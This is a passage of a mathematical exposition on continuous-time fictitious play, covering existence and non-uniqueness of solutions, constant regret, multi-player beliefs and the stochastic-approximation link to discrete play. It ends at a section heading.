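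At exactly 1/3, where the two rows tie, one might hope to restore an ordinary equation with a rule for breaking ties, such as always choosing Top. The game of matching pennies shows why this fails. Each player chooses heads or tails, and the row player wins if the choices match while the column player wins if they differ. Suppose that both players' frequencies start at one half, so both players are indifferent, and that they then play some pure pair for a short time:

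| Pair played (row, column) | What goes wrong immediately |
|---|---|
| Heads, heads | The row player's frequency of heads rises above one half, so the column player should play tails |
| Heads, tails | The column player's frequency of tails rises above one half, so the row player should play tails |
| Tails, tails | The row player's frequency of tails rises above one half, so the column player should play heads |
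| Tails, heads | The column player's frequency of heads rises above one half, so the row player should play heads |

Whichever pair of pure actions the players choose, one of them stops playing a best reply an instant later. They can satisfy the rule only if each mixes heads and tails equally, which keeps the frequencies constant. So the continuous rule has to allow mixtures at ties, even though the discrete rule uses only pure actions.

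Some authors, including Monderer, Samet and Sela, nevertheless use a narrower definition of continuous fictitious play. It admits only piecewise linear paths, with the players using pure actions on each piece, and the switching times cannot accumulate at any finite time. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk note that this version is easier to handle but that in many games it has no solution from some starting points. The centre of matching pennies is such a point, because a path under this definition must begin with a pure pair played for a positive length of time, and the table rules out all four pairs.

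### What counts as a solution

A solution of continuous fictitious play is an absolutely continuous function $x(t)$, defined for $t\ge1$, that satisfies the inclusion at almost every time, meaning at all times except a set of total length zero. The definition allows exceptions because a path has a corner, and so no velocity, whenever a player switches.

Absolutely continuous paths are those that one can recover from their velocities by integration:

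$$x(t)=x(1)+\int_1^t\dot x(\tau)\,d\tau .$$

Ordinary continuity would not be enough, because a continuous function can climb from 0 to 1 even though its velocity is zero at almost every time. Beliefs could then drift in this way without the inclusion constraining them. Oyama (2014), in *Lecture Notes on Set-Valued Dynamical Systems*, shows that solutions also have a speed limit, which the definition does not require. On the logarithmic clock, no solution moves faster than $L$, the greatest distance between any two points in the set of pairs of mixed actions.

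When only the row player follows the rule, *Stochastic Approximations and Differential Inclusions* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin, 2005) changes only the column player's part of the inclusion, replacing best replies with the set of all mixed actions. The column player's frequencies may then move in any direction that some action would produce, so a result that holds for every solution holds against every such opponent.

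### Why solutions exist

Benaïm and colleagues state conditions under which an inclusion of this kind has a solution from every starting point. The set of allowed velocities at each point must be nonempty, compact (closed and bounded) and convex (containing every mixture of its members). The map from points to these sets must also have a closed graph, which means that if $a_k$ is allowed at $x_k$ for every $k$, and the $a_k$ converge to $a$ while the $x_k$ converge to $x$, then $a$ is allowed at $x$. They also limit how fast velocities may grow far from the origin, a condition that frequencies always satisfy because they stay in a bounded set.

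Best replies meet these conditions in every finite game. At least one action always has the highest expected payoff, so the set of best replies is nonempty. It consists of all mixtures of the tied actions, so it is compact and convex. The graph is closed because expected payoffs vary continuously with beliefs. If $a_k$ is a best reply to $x_k$ for every $k$, and $a_k \to a$ and $x_k \to x$, then $a$ is a best reply to $x$. In the example with the threshold at 1/3, the graph looks like a step whose vertical part is filled in. A rule that always chose Top at 1/3 would break the closed-graph condition, since Bottom is the best reply at every belief just below 1/3. A rule that allowed Top and Bottom at 1/3 but no mixtures would have a closed graph, but its set of replies at 1/3 would not be convex.

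Oyama's proof shows where convexity matters. Take any continuous path $x(s)$ from the chosen start, whether or not it obeys the rule. At each time pick a best reply $v(s)$ to $x(s)$, in such a way that one can integrate $v$. Then draw a second path $y$ from the same start that always heads for $v$, so that $\dot y=v-y$. This path is

$$y(s)=e^{-s}y(0)+\int_0^s e^{\,r-s}\,v(r)\,dr,$$

a weighted average of mixed actions, so it never leaves the set of mixed actions. Different choices of $v$ give different second paths. If one of them is the original path $x$, then $x$ always heads for a best reply to itself and is a solution.

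Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which game theorists often use to prove that equilibria exist, guarantees such a path if the set of second paths is nonempty, compact and convex and has a closed graph. The speed limit $L$ makes the set compact. Because the set of best replies is convex, a mixture of two second paths is again a second path. Convexity also ensures that the limit of a sequence of second paths still follows the rule. The velocity of the limiting path at a given moment comes from averages of velocities over ever shorter intervals, and an average of several best replies is certain to be a best reply only if mixtures count. If mixtures did not count, players could alternate between heads and tails ever more rapidly, and the limit of these paths would stand still at a mixture that the rule forbids.

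Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2022), credit Harris's *On the Rate of Convergence of Continuous-Time Fictitious Play* (1998) with showing that the best-reply dynamic has an absolutely continuous solution.

### One start, many solutions

None of these conditions ensures a unique solution. A continuous-time example is the coordination game with payoffs of 1 and $\sqrt2$, in which two discrete-time fictitious players never coordinate. Suppose the players again open with (L, R), so that at $t=1$ the row player has always played L and the column player has always played R. The row player's best reply is R and the column player's is L. Both switch, and the beliefs move in a straight line towards (R, L). At time $t$ the row player has used L with frequency $1/t$ and the column player with frequency $1-1/t$.

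By time $t$, the row player would have earned $t-1$ with L and $\sqrt2$ with R, and the column player would have earned $\sqrt2$ with L and $t-1$ with R. Both players therefore become indifferent at $t=1+\sqrt2\approx2.414$. The frequencies of L are then 0.414 for the row player and 0.586 for the column player, which is the mixed equilibrium. The continuous players reach this point exactly, while the discrete players keep jumping back and forth across it.

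From there, the inclusion has several solutions. The players may stay forever, if the row player keeps playing L with probability 0.414 and the column player with probability 0.586. They may also leave for (L, L) or (R, R), either at once or after a wait of any length. As soon as both play L, both frequencies of L rise, and L becomes the only best reply for each of them. The same holds for R. They cannot leave for (L, R) or (R, L). If the row player moved to R and the column player to L, for instance, the row player's frequency of L would drop below 0.414, and the column player's only best reply would be R.

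The table follows four of these solutions. Each entry gives the row player's frequency of L and then the column player's.

| Time | Stays for ever | Leaves at once for (L, L) | Leaves at once for (R, R) | Leaves at $t=10$ for (L, L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 2.414 | 0.414, 0.586 | 0.414, 0.586 | 0.414, 0.586 | 0.414, 0.586 |
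| 10 | 0.414, 0.586 | 0.859, 0.900 | 0.100, 0.141 | 0.414, 0.586 |
| 100 | 0.414, 0.586 | 0.986, 0.990 | 0.010, 0.014 | 0.941, 0.959 |

In a smooth differential equation, velocities near a rest point are near zero, and a path at rest never moves again. Here the velocity jumps. Just beside the equilibrium, on the (L, L) side, the frequencies already move with velocity $(0.586,\,0.414)/t$, so a path can leave without an initial push. Benaïm and colleagues give a one-dimensional example of the same effect. A point moves right at speed 1 whenever it is to the right of zero, and at zero it can have any speed between 0 and 1. A path starting at zero can stay there for any length of time and then leave.

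Gilboa and Matsui treated this freedom as a fact about societies, not a technical nuisance. At a mixed equilibrium everyone is indifferent, so even perfectly rational people have no compelling reason to keep the proportions fixed. If behaviour drifted towards one pure equilibrium and people noticed, they would probably follow. Gilboa and Matsui concluded that such a mixed equilibrium is unlikely to last.

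In this game the ambiguity arises only from starting points where the two frequencies of L sum to exactly 1, because only those paths reach the mixed equilibrium. When the sum is greater than 1, the only solution leads to (L, L), and when it is smaller, the only solution leads to (R, R). A small bias therefore ends the miscoordination much sooner than in discrete time. With the same bias of 0.05 of a stage that let the discrete players coordinate at stage 42, the row player's L catches up with R at $t\approx2.364$, slightly before the column player would switch, and the two coordinate from then on.

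*On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games* (2017) proves more generally that solutions in potential games are unique from almost every start. It is therefore "relatively safe" in these games to treat the inclusion as an ordinary differential equation with a jump in it. A potential game has a single function whose change equals any player's gain from changing action alone. In the $\sqrt2$ game, this function is 0 when the players match, $-\sqrt2$ at (L, R) and $-1$ at (R, L). Outside this class, multiple solutions can produce stranger behaviour. The handbook chapter on population games cites Hofbauer's examples of solutions that cycle in and out of equilibrium for ever. A theorem about continuous fictitious play therefore has to cover every solution from a given start, however the players resolve their indifference.

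## Why continuous-time fictitious play is Hannan consistent, 1997 to 2013

Once a player starts following continuous fictitious play, their total regret stays constant. Their average regret at time $t$ is therefore $C/t$, where $C$ depends only on play before then. This holds for every solution of the differential inclusion and against every opponent, so the continuous rule is Hannan consistent.

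### The proof

Suppose that the row player follows the rule from time 1 onwards. Let $p_i(t)$ be the probability that this player puts on row $i$ at time $t$. Let $u_i(t)$ be the payoff of row $i$ against the column player's action at that moment, or its expected payoff if the column player mixes. The cumulative payoff of row $i$ and the row player's own total are

$$S_i(t)=S_i(1)+\int_1^t u_i(\tau)\,d\tau,\qquad G(t)=G(1)+\int_1^t\sum_i p_i(\tau)\,u_i(\tau)\,d\tau .$$

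The values at time 1 come from the first unit of play, in which the players may do anything. As in discrete time, let $M(t)=\max_i S_i(t)$ be the highest cumulative payoff. The total regret is $M(t)-G(t)$, and the regret is this amount divided by $t$. Because $S_i(t)/t$ is the expected payoff of row $i$ against the current belief, a best reply uses only rows whose cumulative payoff equals $M(t)$.

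The highest cumulative payoff $M$ is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most a constant times the elapsed time. If no payoff is larger than $B$ in absolute value, each cumulative payoff $S_i$ changes by at most $B|t-s|$ between times $s$ and $t$. The same bound holds for $M$. If row $i$ has the highest cumulative payoff at time $t$, then $M(t)=S_i(t)$ and $M(s)\ge S_i(s)$, so $M(t)-M(s)\le S_i(t)-S_i(s)\le B|t-s|$. Swapping $s$ and $t$ gives the same bound on $M(s)-M(t)$. Because $M$ is Lipschitz, it has a derivative at almost every time, and integrating that derivative gives back $M$, up to its starting value.

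Now take a time $t$ at which $M$ and all the $S_i$ have derivatives, and let $i$ be a row in the lead. The difference $M-S_i$ is never negative, and at time $t$ it is zero. It is therefore at a minimum, so its derivative is zero and

$$M'(t)=S_i'(t)=u_i(t).$$

If several rows lead at time $t$, the equation holds for each of them. Economists call a result of this kind an envelope theorem.

The row player's total grows at the rate $\sum_i p_i(t)u_i(t)$. Every row with positive probability is in the lead, so every payoff that counts in this sum equals $M'(t)$. Since the probabilities add up to 1,

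$$G'(t)=M'(t)\quad\text{at almost every } t .$$

Integrating from 1 to $t$ gives $M(t)-M(1)=G(t)-G(1)$. The total regret therefore keeps the value $C=M(1)-G(1)$ that it had at time 1, and the regret is

$$r(t)=\frac{C}{t}.$$

In discrete time, the total regret was the sum of the switching losses. These losses are zero in continuous time, because a player switches only at an exact tie.

The constant $C$ is at most $D$, the largest difference between two payoffs in the same column, because regret over the first unit of play cannot exceed $D$. In the game with payoffs 2, 0, 0 and 1, a row player who opens with Bottom against Left has $C=2$ and a regret of $2/t$. The constant can also be negative. If the opponent and the player both switch actions halfway through the first unit, the player may have earned more than any fixed action would have, and the regret then rises towards zero from below.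 For this reason Monderer and colleagues prove a weaker form of their Rosy Theorem in continuous time, in which a player's expected payoff can fall short of the average payoff so far, but by no more than $c/t$ for some constant $c$.

### From simple paths to every solution

Monderer and colleagues published the first version of the theorem in 1997. They proved that in every continuous fictitious play the difference between the expected payoff and the average payoff tends to zero. Between two switches, the player uses one fixed action, so both $M$ and the player's total grow at the rate of that action's current payoff, and the difference between them is constant. Neither total jumps at a switch, so the difference stays the same from one interval to the next.

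This argument relies on their narrower definition of continuous fictitious play, which excludes paths on which a player mixes, such as those that stay at a mixed equilibrium. Sorin derived the same formula by differentiating $t$ times the expected payoff and applying an envelope theorem.

Viossat and Zapechelnyuk proved the result for every solution of the inclusion. They use the logarithmic clock $s=\log t$, on which the frequencies of joint play always move towards the pair of actions in use. Consider the player's regret for not having always used the mixed action $p$ that the player is using now. It is the payoff of $p$ against the opponent's past frequencies minus the player's average payoff. As the clock runs, each of these two numbers moves towards a target at a speed equal to its distance from the target. Both have the same target, which is the payoff of $p$ against the opponent's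 current action. The difference between them therefore shrinks at a rate equal to its own size. By the envelope theorem the largest regret $v$ changes at the same rate, so

$$\dot v=-v,\qquad v(s)=e^{-s}\,v(0),$$

which is $C/t$ in ordinary time.

They also use this calculation to explain why discrete play is different. When a player regrets not having used an action, playing it always reduces that regret. In continuous time, the action in use is still a best reply a moment later, so the largest regret also falls. In discrete time, another action may have the largest regret by the end of the stage.

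The game with payoffs of 1 and $\sqrt2$ is a good test of the extension, since it has many solutions after the opening (L, R). The row player's average payoff by time 100 is 0.57 if play stays at the mixed equilibrium, 0.98 if it leaves at once for (L, L), and 1.38 if it leaves at once for (R, R). The total regret is $\sqrt2$ in all three cases, so the average regret at time 100 is 0.014. With two discrete fictitious players and the same opening, the average regret never falls below 0.586.

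Monderer and colleagues also let players weight past moments unequally when they form beliefs. Let $f(t)$ be the weight that the belief at time $t$ gives to the latest moment, and suppose that the relative weights of any two past moments never change. The gap between the expected payoff and the average payoff, calculated with the same weights, is then proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\int f(\tau)\,d\tau\Big).$$

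Ordinary fictitious play has $f(\tau)=1/\tau$, for which the formula again gives $1/t$. The gap vanishes whenever the integral grows without limit, so players must keep giving enough weight to new experience. The condition on relative weights matters too. Monderer and colleagues describe a game of matching pennies in which both players forget everything before the previous round. A player who has just switched expects to win at every moment, but the payoffs over the remembered period average at most zero.

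### Ties

While two rows are tied for the lead, the player may use either, and the opponent cannot make the chosen row earn a lower payoff than the other for any positive length of time.

Suppose that rows $i$ and $k$ tie on a set of times of positive length, which need not contain an interval. The difference $S_i-S_k$ is zero throughout the set, and almost every time in the set is a limit of other times in it. Wherever the difference has a derivative at such a time, that derivative must be zero. Since the derivative is $u_i-u_k$, the two rows have equal current payoffs at almost every moment of the tie. If the opponent's play then gives one row a higher payoff, the tie ends and the player is on the better row from then on.

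In the game with payoffs 2, 0, 0 and 1, an opponent who predicts every move can hold a discrete-time player's payoff at zero, but not a continuous-time player's. Suppose the players open with Bottom and Left for one unit of time. Top would then have earned 2 and Bottom nothing, so the row player moves to Top, the column player moves to Right, and Bottom catches up at time 3. The column player cannot end this tie, because they would choose Right if Top moved ahead and Left if Bottom did, and the other row would catch up. For the tie to last, both rows must earn the same, which requires the column player to play Left with probability 1/3. Each row then earns 2/3 per unit of time, so the row player does too, whatever mixture they use.

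Against the same opponent, each row would have earned 20 in total, whether by time 30 in continuous time or after 30 discrete stages. The row player has received 18 in continuous time but nothing in discrete time.

In continuous fictitious play, the column player cannot watch the row player's actual choice at every instant and immediately pick the column that pays nothing against it. If the row player received nothing at almost every time, $M$ would stay constant, because it grows exactly as fast as the row player's total payoff. But $M(t)$ is at least $2t/3$, since one of the two rows always does that well against the column player's past play. The column player may know the row player's current mixture but cannot respond to the individual draws, because the model calculates the payoff at each moment as if the two players mixed independently.

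### The hostile sequence in continuous time

The payoff sequence that defeats discrete fictitious play becomes harmless if each payoff vector lasts for one unit of time and the player can switch at any moment. The player starts at time 0 with action 1, which leads from the beginning:

| Unit of time | Payoffs of actions 1 and 2 | Action in the first half | Action in the second half | Received in this unit | Cumulative payoffs afterwards | Received in total |
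|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2, 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2, 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2, 1 | 3/2 |
| 4 | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 3/2, 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 5/2, 2 | 5/2 |

At the start of each unit from the second onwards, the leading action stops earning, and the other needs half a unit to make up its deficit of 1/2. During that half the player earns nothing and $M$ does not grow. At the midpoint the two actions tie and the player switches. The player's total and $M$ then both grow at rate 1 for the rest of the unit, so the total regret is zero throughout. A player who spent the first unit on action 2 would end it with a total regret of 1/2 and keep that total from then on. This gives a regret of $1/(2t)$, whereas the discrete player's regret tends to 1/2.

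A player who can revise only at regular intervals falls between the two. With three chances to revise per unit, the tie at the midpoint comes halfway between two chances, so the player switches 1/6 of a unit late and earns 1/3 per unit instead of 1/2. With 101 chances, the player earns 0.495. More frequent revision helps here because it does not make the payoffs change faster, as it would against an opponent who predicts each revision.

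The result also depends on the player reacting without delay. Suppose that the player responds at each moment to the cumulative payoffs from $\delta$ units of time earlier. An opponent can then switch the payoffs between (0, 1) and (1, 0) every $2\delta$ units, timed so that the action with the higher cumulative payoff changes in the middle of each spell. The player learns of each change exactly when the payoffs switch again, and so always uses the wrong action and earns nothing. The regret tends to 1/2 however short the delay is.

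### Any opponent

The proof assumes that the row player follows the rule, but assumes nothing about how the column player chooses. The column player may follow the same rule, keep to one action, mix at random, or know the row player's rule and try to exploit it. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk note this unilateral property in a remark. Monderer and colleagues define continuous fictitious play for all players to keep the notation simple, but say that each of their theorems also holds when only one player follows it.

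Constant total regret against every opponent is a stronger guarantee than any known for discrete play. *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* (2026) gives a discrete-time rule that keeps every player's total regret bounded forever in every finite game, but only if all players follow it. Against arbitrary opponents, the total regret of Hannan's rule grows like $\sqrt n$.

Ying (2024), in *A note on continuous-time online learning*, gives another short proof that makes no assumption about the opponent. The learner faces any path of payoffs between 0 and 1 and uses a smoothed version of the rule, in which action $i$ has a probability proportional to $e^{\beta S_i(t)}$. The larger $\beta$ is, the closer the rule comes to following the leader. In place of the highest cumulative payoff, Ying uses a smooth function that is never below it:

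$$M_\beta(t)=\frac1\beta\ln\sum_i e^{\beta S_i(t)} .$$

By the chain rule, $M_\beta$ grows at the rate of the learner's expected payoff, so the learner's total expected payoff by time $T$ is $M_\beta(T)-M_\beta(0)$. With $d$ actions and all cumulative payoffs starting at zero, $M_\beta(0)=(\ln d)/\beta$, so the total regret is at most $(\ln d)/\beta$ for any length of play. With two actions and $\beta=10$, the bound is about 0.07. As $\beta$ tends to infinity the bound tends to zero, and Ying concludes that following the leader is optimal in continuous time.

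*No-regret learning in harmonic games* (2024) states the general form of this bound. A player may smooth the best reply by subtracting a penalty $h(p)$ from the expected payoff of each mixture $p$ and choosing the mixture with the highest result. The total regret is then at most the difference between the largest and smallest values of $h$. Fictitious play is the case with no penalty.

Smoothing is essential in discrete time. Kwon and Mertikopoulos (2014), in *A continuous-time approach to online optimization*, split the regret bound of a smoothed discrete rule into the bound for its continuous counterpart and a term for the difference between discrete and continuous payoffs. Either part can be made as small as desired, but not both at once, because a rule that does better in continuous time loses more when moved to discrete time. Unsmoothed fictitious play is the extreme case, where the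 continuous part can be zero but the loss from discrete stages can last forever. The formula that Ying quotes for a good discrete rule accordingly sets $\beta=\sqrt{2\ln d/T}$ for $T$ rounds, so longer games need more smoothing.

### Where joint play goes

If both players follow continuous fictitious play, both regrets tend to zero. In a zero-sum game the sum of the regrets is the duality gap, so the gap also falls like $1/t$. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) contrasts this rate with that of the much slower discrete process. In other games, vanishing regret restricts joint play but does not determine it. Hart and Mas-Colell note in *Regret-Based Continuous-Time Dynamics* that an analysis of regret must track joint play, not only the marginals.

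The Hannan set consists of the joint distributions at which neither player has positive regret, also called coarse correlated equilibria. At such a distribution, neither player would gain by committing to a fixed action while the other player's frequencies stayed the same. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that the joint play of two continuous fictitious players approaches a smaller set, the reduced Hannan set, in which each player's largest regret is exactly zero. Ostrovski and van Strien prove the same result in *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play* (2013) and remark that it was already implicit in the literature.

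Requiring regret to be exactly zero excludes some good outcomes. In the game that pays both players 1 when their actions match, if the players alternate between the two matching pairs, each has a regret of $-1/2$. The Hannan set includes this outcome, but the reduced set does not. Continuous fictitious play cannot approach it, because in the long run a player using the rule earns no more than the best fixed action would.

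Joint play may approach the Hannan set without converging to any one point in it. Even if it does converge, the limit need not be an equilibrium, and some points in the set are very unreasonable. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk construct a coordination game in which each of the two actions has a copy that always pays $\varepsilon$ less, so the copies are strictly dominated. Suppose the players use only the copies, coordinating on each one half the time. Each player averages $1-\varepsilon$, while a fixed original would earn 1/2, so neither has positive regret when $\varepsilon\le1/2$. Fictitious play never comes near this point, because a copy is never a best reply, so the Hannan set contains much more than the points where fictitious play can end up.

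### Payoffs compared with equilibrium

Vanishing regret guarantees a minimum payoff. Against any belief, some row does at least as well as the value of the zero-sum game with the row player's payoffs, which is the most the row player can secure against any opponent. The player's average payoff is therefore at least this value minus $C/t$. The payoff at an equilibrium may be higher, and Ostrovski and van Strien compared it with the average payoff.

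As the regret vanishes, the average payoff approaches the payoff that the player expects against the current belief. If that expected payoff is lowest at the equilibrium beliefs, a player using fictitious play earns at least the equilibrium payoff in the long run. In Shapley's game with payoffs 2, 1 and 0, for example, each column contains each payoff once, so the expected payoffs of the three rows always add up to 3 and the largest is at least 1. It is exactly 1 only if the belief gives each column probability 1/3. Two players who cycle forever therefore both average more than their equilibrium payoff of 1.

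Ostrovski and van Strien prove a result of this type for a family of games that generalises Shapley's. In some of these games, fictitious play has a cycle on which both players earn more than at equilibrium at every moment, not only on average. The equilibrium of these games is also their only correlated equilibrium, so on this cycle both players earn more than at any correlated equilibrium. Correlated equilibrium is a stricter condition than having no regret, because it also rules out gains from replacing one particular action wherever it occurs.

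Ostrovski and van Strien also show that whether fictitious play earns more than equilibrium can change even when the players' behaviour does not. Adding a constant to all of the row player's payoffs in one column changes what the row player earns but not which row is best, so the paths of fictitious play stay the same. For every game with a unique equilibrium that gives all actions positive probability, they find constants that make the equilibrium the worst point for both players' expected payoffs, so that fictitious play earns more than equilibrium. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a familiar example of the same effect. Suppose cooperation pays 3 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector, while defection pays 5 and 1. Mutual cooperation then pays each player 3, and mutual defection pays 1. Subtracting 3 from the payoffs against a cooperator leaves every best reply unchanged, but mutual cooperation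 now pays 0, less than mutual defection, so the dilemma disappears.

Fictitious play can also earn both players less than the equilibrium. Ostrovski and van Strien generated three-by-three games at random and found one in which both players would earn 0 at the equilibrium, but simulated play from almost every start approaches a cycle with payoffs of about $-0.5$ for one player and $-0.25$ for the other. Neither player has any regret in the long run, because no fixed action would have done better against the frequencies that the other player used. They had difficulty finding such a game and conjecture that these games make up at most 1% of all games with payoffs between 0 and 1. They also conjecture that in most games with a unique, fully mixed equilibrium, typical paths of fictitious play have higher average payoffs than the equilibrium.

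### Three or more players

With more than two players, the theorem holds only if a player forms beliefs about the opponents' joint play. A player could instead record each opponent's frequencies separately and multiply them, as if the opponents acted independently. Sorin calls these two versions correlated and independent fictitious play. They are the same when there is only one opponent.

Suppose that player 1 bets on whether players 2 and 3 will show the same side of a coin. "Same" pays 1 if they match, and "Different" pays 1.2 if they do not. Players 2 and 3 switch together between heads and tails, starting with heads and showing each side for one unit of time. Each soon has a frequency of heads close to 1/2. Player 1 multiplies these frequencies to get a probability of about 1/2 that they match, and so expects 0.5 from "Same" and 0.6 from "Different". From shortly after time 3, player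 1 always bets on "Different" and receives nothing, while "Same" would have paid 1 at every moment. The regret tends to 1, in continuous time and without any rapid switching. A player who kept a record of joint play would see that players 2 and 3 always match and would bet on "Same".

The proof fails for the independent version because it relies on the best reply being the action with the highest cumulative payoff. An action's cumulative payoff depends on which moves the opponents made together. If player 1 forms a belief by multiplying the opponents' separate frequencies, the action with the highest expected payoff may not be the one with the highest cumulative payoff. If the belief is about joint play, the proof works with each joint move of the opponents treated as a column. Sorin notes that a player can follow this version without observing the opponents' moves, by recording the payoff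 each of their own actions would have given at every moment and choosing the action with the highest average.

Monderer and colleagues defined beliefs over joint moves and wrote that their theorems "do not seem to apply" to independent beliefs. The coin example confirms this for a single player who faces arbitrary opponents. The exception is games in which each player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from separate two-player games with each opponent. In these games, the separate frequencies of each opponent's moves are enough to determine the expected payoff, and Viossat and Zapechelnyuk note that joint and independent beliefs lead to the same best replies.

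Beliefs about joint play make it harder to prove that solutions exist when all the players follow the rule. The general existence theorem requires the set of allowed velocities to be convex. Suppose that players 2 and 3 are both indifferent between heads and tails. Both may play heads, and both may play tails, but independent players cannot produce a half-and-half mixture of these two joint moves, since their moves would sometimes differ. The set of allowed joint moves is therefore not convex. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk instead construct solutions directly. At each point they restrict the players to their current best replies, choose an equilibrium of this smaller game, and let everyone play it until some player gains a new best reply, then repeat the procedure from there. Along the resulting path every player's regret falls like $1/t$, as it does with two players.

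## From discrete to continuous time by stochastic approximation, 2005

Players in discrete fictitious play can keep regret that would vanish in continuous time, but Benaïm and colleagues proved in 2005 that their beliefs increasingly move like solutions of the differential inclusion. The proof extends stochastic approximation, a method for studying step-by-step processes through the continuous motion they resemble. Their theorem lets researchers find where discrete beliefs end up by analysing continuous paths, which is usually easier.

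### The method for ordinary differential equations

The method applies to recursions of the form

$$x_{n+1}-x_n=\gamma_{n+1}\big[F(x_n)+U_{n+1}\big].$$

Here $F(x_n)$ is the average direction of movement at $x_n$, $U_{n+1}$ is random noise with mean zero given the past, and $\gamma_{n+1}$ is the step size. Lennart Ljung introduced the method in 1977. The idea is that when the steps are small, the noise averages out and $x_n$ follows the differential equation $\dot x=F(x)$.

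The share of heads in a series of coin tosses is a simple example. If the coin lands heads with probability $p$, and $x_n$ is the share of heads in the first $n$ tosses, then

$$x_{n+1}-x_n=\frac{1}{n+1}\big[(p-x_n)+U_{n+1}\big],$$

where $U_{n+1}$ is $1-p$ for heads and $-p$ for tails. The corresponding equation is $\dot x=p-x$. All its solutions tend to $p$, and so does the share of heads.

The step sizes have to tend to zero but add up to infinity. If they stayed at 1/10, each toss would move $x_n$ noticeably, and $x_n$ would never settle. If they added up to a finite number, $x_n$ could stop short of $p$. With steps of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, for example, half of the initial distance to $p$ would remain forever, even without noise. Steps of $1/n$ meet both requirements.

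These steps also make the noise fade. Between toss 1,000 and toss 2,718, the average movement closes 63% of the distance between the share of heads and $p$, while the noise typically shifts the share by about 0.008 if the coin is fair. Between toss 1,000,000 and toss 2,718,000, the average movement again closes 63% of the distance, but the noise typically shifts the share by only about 0.0002. In *Stochastic Approximations and Differential Inclusions, Part II*, Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin give two sufficient conditions for the noise to fade. Either its variance is bounded and the squares of the steps have a finite sum, or the noise itself is bounded and the steps shrink faster than $1/\log n$.

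Most early work assumed that $F$ was simple, for example linear or always pointing down the slope of a cost function. Learning in games can produce more complicated motion, such as the cycles in Shapley's game. In the 1990s, Michel Benaïm and Morris Hirsch described where such a process can end up for much more general functions $F$. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin then replaced the function with a set of allowed velocities.

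### Fictitious play as a recursion without noise

The 2005 theorem requires the conditions that guarantee a differential inclusion has solutions. The map $F$ must have a closed graph, and each set $F(x)$ of allowed velocities must be nonempty, compact and convex. $F$ must also grow at most linearly, meaning that for some constant $c$ no velocity in $F(x)$ is longer than $c(1+\|x\|)$, which prevents a path from running off to infinity in a finite time. Fictitious play meets all these conditions. The theorem concerns inclusions on the whole space, but frequencies occupy only part of it, so Benaïm and colleagues give each point outside that part the best replies of the nearest point inside.

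The beliefs in discrete fictitious play follow the recursion above with $\gamma_{n+1}=1/(n+1)$, $F(x)=BR(x)-x$ and $U_{n+1}=0$, so there is no noise despite the name "stochastic approximation". Breaking ties at random adds none, because every action a player might choose is in the set of best replies. The conclusions therefore hold for every sequence of play that obeys the rule, not only with probability one. Sorin calls a noise-free process of this kind a discrete deterministic approximation.

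### The clock and the interpolated path

To compare the discrete beliefs with continuous paths, one places the belief $x_n$ at the time

$$\tau_n=1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n$$

and joins successive beliefs with straight lines. For large $n$, $\tau_n$ is close to $\log n+0.577$, so this is the logarithmic clock of the best-reply dynamic with a different starting time. Stages 1,000 to 2,718 take one unit of time on it. Later units contain far more stages:

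| Stage $n$ | Time $\tau_n$ | Stages in the next unit of time | Largest possible change in a frequency at the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.93 | about 18 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 5.19 | about 170 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 7.49 | about 1,700 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.39 | about 1.7 million | 0.000001 |

Stage $n+1$ lasts $1/(n+1)$ units of time, and the beliefs $x_n$ change by $(a_{n+1}-x_n)/(n+1)$, where $a_{n+1}$ is the pair of actions played. The interpolated path therefore has velocity $a_{n+1}-x_n$ throughout the stage. This velocity satisfies the inclusion at the start of the stage but may not satisfy it later, because the beliefs move while the actions stay the same.

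In the game with payoffs 2, 0, 0 and 1, the row player should switch from Bottom to Top when the believed probability of Left passes 1/3. If the column player has chosen Left in 333 of the first 1,000 stages, the row player's belief is 0.333, so Bottom is the best reply. If the column player chooses Left in the next stage, the interpolated belief passes 1/3 halfway through that stage and ends at 0.3337. For the second half of the stage, the row player's frequencies still move towards Bottom.

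The row player's information is at most one stage old, and the effect of a single stage on the beliefs shrinks as play continues. If $L$ is the greatest distance between two pairs of mixed actions, then throughout stage $n+1$ the interpolated path is within $L/(n+1)$ of a point where the inclusion allows its velocity. The path is therefore a perturbed solution. In general, a perturbed solution's velocity at time $t$ must be within $\delta(t)$ of one that the inclusion allows at some point within $\delta(t)$ of the path's position at that time, where $\delta(t)$ tends to zero. The definition also permits a noise term, as long as its total effect over any fixed length of time tends to zero.

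Players who make small mistakes can also produce perturbed solutions. Suppose that at stage $n$ they may choose any action whose expected payoff is within $\varepsilon_n$ of the best, with $\varepsilon_n$ tending to zero. A nearly optimal action need not be the best reply to any nearby belief. In an example by Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, the first action pays 1 against Left and 0 against Right, the second pays 0 and 1, and the third always pays slightly less than 1/2. Against an even belief the third action is nearly as good as the other two, but it is not a best reply to any belief. Such actions can be ignored in the long run, because $\varepsilon_n$ eventually becomes smaller than the amount by which they fall short of the best payoff.

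Swenson, Kar and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness Properties in Fictitious-Play-Type Algorithms*, prove that this holds uniformly over all beliefs, and point out that an earlier proof had overlooked the need for uniformity. The mistakes may shrink arbitrarily slowly. In one application, players on a network learn about one another's frequencies only through messages from their neighbours, and the theorem still applies if each player's estimates eventually become accurate.

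### Where a perturbed solution can end up

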